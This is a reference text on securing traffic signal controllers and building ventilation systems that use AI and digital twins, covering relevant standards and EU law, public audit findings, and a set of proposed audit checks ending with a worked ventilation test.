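Traffic equipment has its own standards, which become binding mainly when road authorities put them in purchase contracts. In the United States, NEMA TS 2 covers signal controllers and cabinets, including the monitor that blocks conflicting green lights. EN 12675 sets functional safety requirements for signal controllers in Europe. These safety rules and the monitor do little to prevent congestion.

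Another US standard, NTCIP 1202, defines the data that a signal controller exchanges with a traffic centre. It includes three checks on vehicle detectors: no activity for too long, a constant call for too long, and too many counts in a minute. If an engineer sets the last limit at 40 vehicles a minute, a forged signal of 20 vehicles a minute would pass, even on an empty road.

NTCIP 1202 also has a timer that returns the controller to its local plan if the traffic centre sends no control command for a set period. If the timer were set to 300 seconds, a broken connection would affect the junction for at most about five minutes. The timer does not protect against an intruder who keeps sending valid commands, because each one restarts it. An engineer can also disable the timer by setting it to zero, so the standard does not guarantee this protection at every junction.

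Traffic standards still require the insecure management protocol that Florida's laboratory staff criticised, so a city that buys compliant equipment may also need to protect the network around it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding law, and its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These, listed in Annex III, include AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

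The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Recital 55, an introductory passage, adds that such components directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

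The table applies that wording to several systems. The classifications are inferences, and a system's exact purpose could change the answer.

| AI system | In a listed sector? | Safety role | Likely high-risk in this category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation control in a school | No | Some, through air quality | No |
| Pressure control in a hospital isolation room | No | Strong | No |
| Pressure protection in a district heating network | Yes | Strong | Yes |
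| Signal timing that chooses among permitted greens | Yes | Mostly affects delay | Probably not |
| Camera software that extends a pedestrian's crossing time | Yes | Strong | Probably |

Ordinary building ventilation therefore appears to fall outside the category. "Supplying heating" most naturally means a service such as district heating, not moving air around an office. Hospital ventilation is not listed either, even for the isolation room, so the category depends little on how dangerous a failure would be. An AI system that controls ventilation could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess.

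Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans. Systems that continue to learn need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become future inputs. Suppliers must also address poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, which would include false reports of vehicle queues sent to a traffic controller that uses machine learning.

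The Article sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum delay under attack. Article 26 deals more directly with the quality of live data. It requires users of high-risk systems to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as they control that data. A city would be unlikely to meet that duty if half its detectors were broken.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them. EU lawmakers signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The duties for AI in products under EU safety law will apply from 2 August 2028.

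The law firm Cooley notes that the Omnibus also clarified the Act's scope, so suppliers should classify their systems against the amended text. The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification may make the boundary clearer. They were in draft when the Omnibus appeared, according to another law firm, Paul, Weiss.

### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's NIS2 Directive applies whether or not a system uses AI. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, water, health and transport. EU countries had to put it into national law by October 2024. Covered organisations must manage risks to the computer systems they use for their services, and send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A covered hospital would therefore have to consider its ventilation controls, but an ordinary office block might not be covered.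 Some city road authorities are also outside the directive, because it exempts public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their work.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as gateways and networked sensors. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited flaws. From 11 December 2027, new products must also be secure by default and have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale, and manufacturers must provide security updates. This should move work from building owners to manufacturers, but the design rules will not apply to most equipment already installed unless someone substantially modifies it.

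### Does compliance prevent incidents?

The evidence that compliant organisations suffer fewer attacks is weak. Honeywell, which sells building control systems, surveyed 603 security and operations leaders in 2026. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations that had passed every compliance audit had suffered a significant incident, compared with 73% of the rest. The rules may still help, because organisations that face more attacks may prepare better for audits, and those with better monitoring may notice more incidents.

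The survey gives more support to the common recommendation to keep a full inventory of equipment. Among organisations that had suffered a significant incident, 42% of those with a good inventory recovered within six hours, compared with 25% of those with a weaker one. The group with weaker inventories had only 91 respondents, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The inventory may not be the cause, however, because well-run organisations may keep better inventories and also recover faster for other reasons.

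### A secure channel and a true reading

Suppose a classroom display shows 920 ppm, and the sensor, network and software all meet the security standards above. The owner can use security technology to answer some questions about that number, but someone has to measure the air to answer others.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the classroom's sensor send the reading? | The sensor's certificate, if nobody has stolen its key |
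| Did anyone change it on the way? | A signature from the sensor itself |
| Is it recent? | A time that the sensor signs together with the reading |
| Is the value possible? | A range check |
| Is the sensor accurate? | A comparison with a calibrated meter |
| Does the air at the sensor match the air people breathe? | An inspection of its position and measurements elsewhere in the room |

Rules on sensor accuracy and position are more likely to appear in ventilation codes than in security standards. California's building energy code, which is binding, requires carbon dioxide sensors to be accurate to within 75 ppm and sets their mounting height. If the system detects a failed sensor, it must return to a set ventilation rate while the room is occupied.

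A classroom sensor that reads 300 ppm low is off by four times the 75 ppm tolerance. The manufacturer certifies accuracy before installation and must also certify that the sensor needs calibration no more than once every five years. A sensor can therefore have the required certification and send validly signed messages for years before anyone checks its readings against the air in the room.

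## Audits: what they have found and what they should check

Auditors can find out whether an owner has the safeguards that standards recommend by asking for records, looking at settings and watching equipment run. The public audits closest to this subject cover building controls, ventilation, military bases and a traffic centre. In most of them, the owner's records were missing, incomplete or wrong.

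### Federal building controls

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the computers that run ventilation, lifts and door locks in federal buildings. For *Federal Facility Cybersecurity* (2014), its auditors visited five buildings around Washington, interviewed ten outside experts, and reviewed 20 of the 110 security assessments by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main landlord.

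GSA had assessed the controls in about 500 of its 1,500 buildings. It planned to assess about 200 more buildings with network-connected controls during the next year. About 800 others had standalone controls, which GSA did not plan to assess until it connected them to a network. GAO pointed out that insiders can attack standalone systems too. In 2009, a security guard at a hospital near Dallas loaded malicious software onto a computer that controlled the air conditioning on two floors.

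The assessments had gaps. In five of the 20, GSA checked whether a device asked for a password but not whether it enforced rules against weak ones. GSA also tested devices in a laboratory with their factory settings and did not check them again after installation. If an installer later switched on remote access, the laboratory result would no longer apply to the installed device.

Nobody at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which protects nearly 9,000 federal buildings, was assessing this risk. DHS received 851 reports of incidents in industrial control systems between fiscal year 2010 and August 2014, only one of them from a federal agency. That single report is weak evidence of how often agencies had incidents, because the reporting rules did not make clear that they covered control systems. DHS clarified the rules in October 2014, partly because GAO had asked about them. Both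 agencies agreed with GAO's recommendations.

GAO's *Federal Buildings* (2018) reported that GSA had upgraded the building automation systems in about 400 buildings to run on its protected network. The work cost about $90,000 per building on average, and up to $3 million for older systems in large buildings. GAO did not evaluate whether GSA's security measures worked, so the report isn't evidence that the upgraded systems would keep an intruder out.

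GSA officials told GAO that GSAlink, software that looks for equipment faults in 81 buildings, reads data from the building automation systems but does not control them. An auditor could confirm this by checking whether GSAlink's accounts have permission to write to those systems.

### Ventilation that nobody had tested

*Audit of GSA's Response to COVID-19* (2023), by GSA's independent Office of Inspector General (OIG), covered 39 air handlers, which auditors selected randomly from 20 buildings they had chosen in four cities. ASHRAE's ventilation standard requires owners to test the outdoor airflow of most air handlers every five years and keep it within 10% of the design minimum. GSA had not done the required test on any of the 39. Building staff said they usually tested only after installation or during renovation, and officials cited the cost.

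The auditors compared outdoor airflow, which independent specialists had measured, with the amount needed for the floor area and number of people. Six air handlers fell short, 11 passed, and GSA lacked the data to judge the other 22. The audit's figure of 72% counts both the six that fell short and the 22 without enough data. Among the 17 with enough data, 35% failed. The auditors also compared airflow with each system's original design. Seven of 13 air handlers failed that comparison, and the other 26 could not be judged.

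In a larger project, GSA's contractors tested 1,808 air handlers in 62 buildings and recommended corrections for 70% of them, at a total cost of more than $20 million. At a courthouse in Atlanta, the building automation system had no programming for minimum outdoor air. A minimum would limit the effect of a false carbon dioxide reading. No attack had caused the omission, and the contractor estimated that the correction would cost $4,000.

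Some of the data that GSA supplied was doubtful. For 48 air handlers in another Atlanta building, it gave the contractor the same number of people (67) and the same floor area (12,918 square feet). At typical office rates of 5 cubic feet of outdoor air per minute for each person and 0.06 for each square foot, such an area needs

$$67 \times 5 + 12{,}918 \times 0.06 \approx 1{,}110$$

cubic feet per minute. If 134 people actually worked there, they would need 1,445. An air handler that delivered 1,110 would pass on paper and fall 23% short in practice, however accurately the contractor measured the airflow. A digital twin that took its occupancy from the same records would repeat the mistake.

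GSA agreed with all five recommendations, and a later list of GSA OIG's recommendations marks them as closed. This does not establish how much air the buildings now receive. GSA had decided not to use a contract option to test 210 more buildings, though it said it would continue testing with the resources it had. A later audit, GSA OIG's *PBS Is Not Effectively Tracking and Monitoring Building Studies*, criticises how GSA's buildings service (PBS) follows up such work. One PBS office had committed more than $133 million to building studies in five years.

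### Repairs that existed only on paper

In *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the inspector general of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) checked whether Air Force installations had fixed known weaknesses. The National Security Agency had assessed control systems at 29 installations between 2019 and 2021. Auditors visited five of these installations and inspected a sample of the most serious weaknesses.

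The Air Force had fixed some weaknesses, partly fixed or planned to fix others, and done nothing about the rest. The public version leaves out the numbers. At one base, the auditors found that a former security manager had reported repairs that nobody had made. They recommended that the base recheck every repair the manager had reported, including those outside the auditors' sample.

Confusion about ownership caused other delays. Air Force officials set some weaknesses aside because they assumed the assessors had examined another organisation's equipment by mistake. They began telling most of the other owners only after the auditors raised the problem. All five bases lacked staff with the necessary cyber security skills. The Air Force agreed with the recommendations and promised to finish the work between September and December 2026.

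DoD OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2025) found that the Navy had made "minimal progress" on weaknesses that assessors had found at 14 installations. Officials said they had fixed some but could not produce documents to support this, and they did not know the status of others. The Navy had not clearly established who owned the systems. The Secretary of the Navy did not respond to the draft report, and DoD OIG's online entry for the audit lists all four recommendations as open.

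In a civilian building, the landlord may own the sensors, a contractor may run the gateway and a vendor may host the digital twin, so each can assume that another will repair a weakness. Auditors should ask for the name of one person responsible for each repair, then inspect the repaired equipment.

### Traffic systems and confidential findings

Few cyber security audits of traffic systems are public in any detail. *An Independent Audit of the Regional Transportation Management Centre's Cybersecurity Controls* (2017), by British Columbia's auditor general, examined a centre that remotely controls lane signals at one bridge and two tunnels. Operators can reverse the direction of a lane at two of those sites. The auditors interviewed staff, visited all three sites and checked documents and system settings. They measured the centre against basic controls published by the Center for Internet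 Security, a US non-profit.

The transport ministry did not have a complete inventory, manage system settings properly, check continuously for vulnerabilities or adequately control administrator accounts. It accepted all five recommendations, but replied that its systems were designed to fail safely and that the auditors had not assessed how well the existing controls worked. The second point is correct, so the audit provides no evidence that the safety measures would have withstood an attack.

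*Cybersecurity Controls Over Critical Systems* (North Carolina Office of the State Auditor, 2025), an audit of the state's transportation department, took 3,421 hours and cost about $488,000. All of its findings and recommendations are confidential. Austin, Texas, also kept the results of its *Traffic Signal Security Audit* (City of Austin, 2011) secret. Secrecy is reasonable while a weakness remains unfixed, but auditors could still publish the number of recommendations and the date by which the owner had carried them out.

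New Orleans OIG's *Traffic Signals Maintenance Report* (2024) concludes that the city lacked the staff, reliable data and procedures to maintain its signals properly. Poor maintenance can also weaken security, because a city with these problems would struggle to tell whether a false vehicle detection came from an attacker or from a damaged sensor loop in the road.

### Documents, settings and live tests

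In a **paper review**, auditors read policies, diagrams, contracts and repair records. They can quickly find a missing rule or an unclear responsibility without touching the equipment, but they would have accepted the records of Air Force repairs that nobody had made.

In a **configuration check**, auditors examine the settings of installed devices. This can reveal a factory password or an account with too much access, but not a broken damper linkage that prevents a correct setting from producing the minimum airflow. Checking only a sample of devices can also miss problems. If 50 of a city's 400 controllers still had their factory passwords, a random check of 20 would miss all 50 about 6% of the time.

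In a **live test**, auditors observe running equipment or a working network. Examples include measuring airflow and threat hunting, in which specialists search a network for signs of an intruder. In *CISA, Coast Guard joint advisory reviews cyber risks found in proactive engagement*, Beard (2025) describes a hunt that revealed inadequate network configuration between an organisation's office computers and its operational technology. Live tests can miss faults that appear only under other conditions, and a careless test can interrupt a service.

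Auditors should normally review the documents first, then the settings, and then run live tests, because the documents show which settings to examine and the settings show which live tests are safe.

### Checks on readings and access

The tables below list 13 checks. In the last column, "guidance" means a published standard or official document recommends the safeguard, and "inferred" means the check follows from the incidents, experiments and audits described in this reference. Most of the specific tests are proposals, even where the safeguard comes from guidance.

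| Question | Evidence to ask for | Test | Sign of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sensors and write paths can affect the equipment? | A list of sensors and of every account that can write to a controller | Find ten installed devices in the list, then compare the listed accounts with the controllers' actual permissions | An unlisted device, or a "read-only" account that can write | Guidance for the inventory; inferred for write paths |
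| Are the readings true? | Calibration records and sensor positions | Put one calibrated meter beside the sensor and another where people sit, for a full day | A difference larger than the stated tolerance, or no stated tolerance | Guidance |
| How old is the data? | Clock settings and the maximum age the software accepts | Disconnect one sensor and time how long the software keeps using its last reading | The screen shows the old reading as current | Guidance for timestamps; inferred for the test |
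| Can the software tell who sent a reading? | A list of device certificates and their expiry dates | On a separate test network, send a reading from a device without a valid certificate | The software accepts it | Guidance |
| Can vendors or cloud services get in when they should not? | Contracts, account lists and access logs | Ask the vendor to try to connect outside the approved hours | The connection succeeds | Guidance |

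Auditors have to check the inventory in both directions. They can find listed devices that no longer exist by working from the list, and unlisted ones, such as a forgotten modem, by starting in the plant room. Many organisations do not know whether their AI can write to controllers, so auditors should treat "unsure" as a failure until someone checks the permissions.

If a carbon dioxide sensor agrees with a meter beside it but reads 200 ppm lower than a meter near the occupants, the sensor is in the wrong place. An auditor can check a traffic detector by comparing its count with a manual count from video, as long as the video doesn't come from the camera that supplies the detector.

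### Checks on models and alarms

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Test | Sign of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is running, and what data did it learn from? | Version records, approval dates and a description of the training data | Compare the running model with the approved copy, then give both the same past inputs | The files or outputs differ without an approved explanation | Guidance for monitoring drift and poisoned data; inferred for the comparison |
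| Does the detector catch faults that matter? | Results for each type and size of fault | Add offsets, frozen values, delays and slow drift to a copy of live data | It misses an error large enough to cause harm, or the owner has only an average score | Inferred |
| Can staff handle the alarms? | One month of alarms and what staff did about each | Count the alarms per shift and trace 20 of them to an outcome | Staff close alarms without investigating | Inferred |

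Auditors can compare model files using a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Even a small change to the file produces a different code. Matching codes show that the owner is running the approved model, but not that the model is good or that its training data was clean.

Before testing the detector, the owner should state how large an error it must catch and how quickly. Otherwise the owner could easily choose a generous pass mark afterwards. Auditors should count false alarms in the same test, at the same threshold, because even a 1% false alarm rate can overwhelm a large site.

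### Checks on control, people and recovery

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Test | Sign of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the limits hold? | Each limit and the device that enforces it | In an empty room, send an airflow command below the minimum | The airflow drops below the minimum, or the optimiser's account can edit the limit | Guidance for limits; inferred for the test |
| Can the site run without the software? | The date, length and result of the last rehearsal | Disconnect the software at a quiet time and run in the fallback state for a full working day | The fallback needs the same sensor, the cloud or an absent employee | Guidance for a fallback; inferred for the rehearsal |
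| Are human approvals real decisions? | Time spent on each approval, rejections and reasons | In a simulator, mix wrong recommendations with correct ones | Operators accept the wrong ones | Guidance for oversight; inferred for the test |
| Can the owner reconstruct a decision? | Logs with the inputs, output, model version and a separate identity for the AI | Pick one past command and ask staff to explain it from the logs alone | The AI shares an account with a technician, or the inputs are missing | Guidance |
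| Can the owner return to a trusted state? | Offline copies of programs, settings, models and wiring records | Restore a spare controller and compare it with the approved copy | The copy is incomplete, or an intruder could have changed it | Inferred |

Approval times are a better sign than approval rates of whether operators are approving without thinking. A high approval rate may only mean that nearly all the recommendations are correct. An operator who accepts 60 recommendations in two minutes, however, has spent an average of two seconds on each, which is too little time to check another instrument. The simulator test should give operators a second instrument to check.

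Backups should include the wiring records, because when an intruder erased those records at the Israeli food plant, engineers had to trace every wire. The owner also needs a backup from before the intrusion began. If an intruder entered in March and staff noticed in June, a backup from May could restore the intruder's changes.

Auditors can run most traffic tests on a spare controller in a workshop, with a real cabinet monitor and lamps. There they can forge a detector call or disconnect the traffic centre without delaying anyone. On the street, they should only observe and compare settings.

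### A short audit of one ventilation twin

Suppose a college uses a digital twin in a vendor's cloud to set the outdoor airflow in its meeting rooms. The owner says the twin will raise an alarm within an hour if a carbon dioxide sensor reads 150 ppm too high or too low. The twin estimates the number of people in a room from the sensor reading and the airflow, and raises the alarm if its estimate differs from the number on the room booking by at least three.

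The auditors read the contract and network diagram, which list one account that can change airflow. They then inspect the local controller and find a second, a vendor's maintenance account that never expires. They report the second account as a failure and have the owner disable it before the live test.

The auditors choose a 90-cubic-metre meeting room with windows that open. The room is not a laboratory, clinic or nursery, and its air does not affect the pressure in any other room. Nine healthy adults agree to sit there for three hours after the auditors explain the test. A ventilation engineer stays with them and watches two calibrated meters, so there are ten people in the room, matching the booking. A colleague at the controller, outside the room, can restore normal operation immediately. The operations manager knows the schedule, but the operator who watches for alarms does not.

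The engineer uses a temporary account to add each offset at the gateway, which removes the offset automatically after an hour. The local controller keeps the airflow at 70 litres per second or more throughout. The engineer adds no offset in the first hour, then makes the sensor read high in the second and low in the third. Testing the high reading first gives the room extra air while the engineer confirms that the offset can be removed.

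With outdoor air at 420 ppm and each person producing 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide per second, the mass balance used earlier predicts these steady results:

| Sensor offset | Display | Calibrated meters | Outdoor airflow | People inferred | Alarm expected from the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 920 ppm | 920 ppm | 100 L/s | 10 | No |
| 150 ppm high | 920 ppm | 770 ppm | 143 L/s | 14 | Yes |
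| 150 ppm low | 920 ppm | 1,070 ppm | 77 L/s | 8 | No |

At 77 litres per second, the room's time constant is about 20 minutes, so an hour is long enough for the air to come close to its new level. The engineer ends the test and restores full ventilation if any of these things happens:

- either meter reads above 1,200 ppm
- the airflow drops below 70 litres per second
- anyone feels unwell or asks to leave
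- a meter fails or the two disagree by more than 100 ppm
- the airflow in another room changes unexpectedly
- a fire alarm sounds, or staff lose contact with the controller

After all ten people leave, the auditors send a command for 20 litres per second to the empty room. The local controller should hold the airflow at 70 litres per second. They then disconnect the twin, and the controller should switch to its fixed fallback airflow within the time the owner has promised. Finally, they remove the offset and the temporary account, check that the display matches the meters, and mark the test data so that the twin does not learn from it.

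If the alarm sounded during the second hour but not the third, this would disprove the owner's claim, because the twin would have missed a 150 ppm error that cut the outdoor air by 23%. It would have missed the error because a sensor that reads 150 ppm low reduces the twin's occupancy estimate by only two people, while one that reads high by the same amount raises it by four. With this rule, the sensor would have to read about 214 ppm low before the alarm sounded, so the detector is less sensitive to the error that deprives people of air. The owner could lower the threshold to two people, but late arrivals and unbooked guests would then cause more false alarms.

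The test would not show that an intruder could reach the gateway, because the owner gave the engineer access. It would also not cover the sensor's accuracy, a slow drift over several weeks, or an attacker who changes the room booking as well. The result would apply to that room and software version, although other rooms with the same alarm rule probably share the weakness.

This failure is stronger evidence than a pass would be, because one missed error disproves a claim that the twin always raises an alarm, while even a detector that often fails will sometimes catch an error. Even if the twin caught the error in each of 20 independent trials, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86%, since a detector with that rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time.
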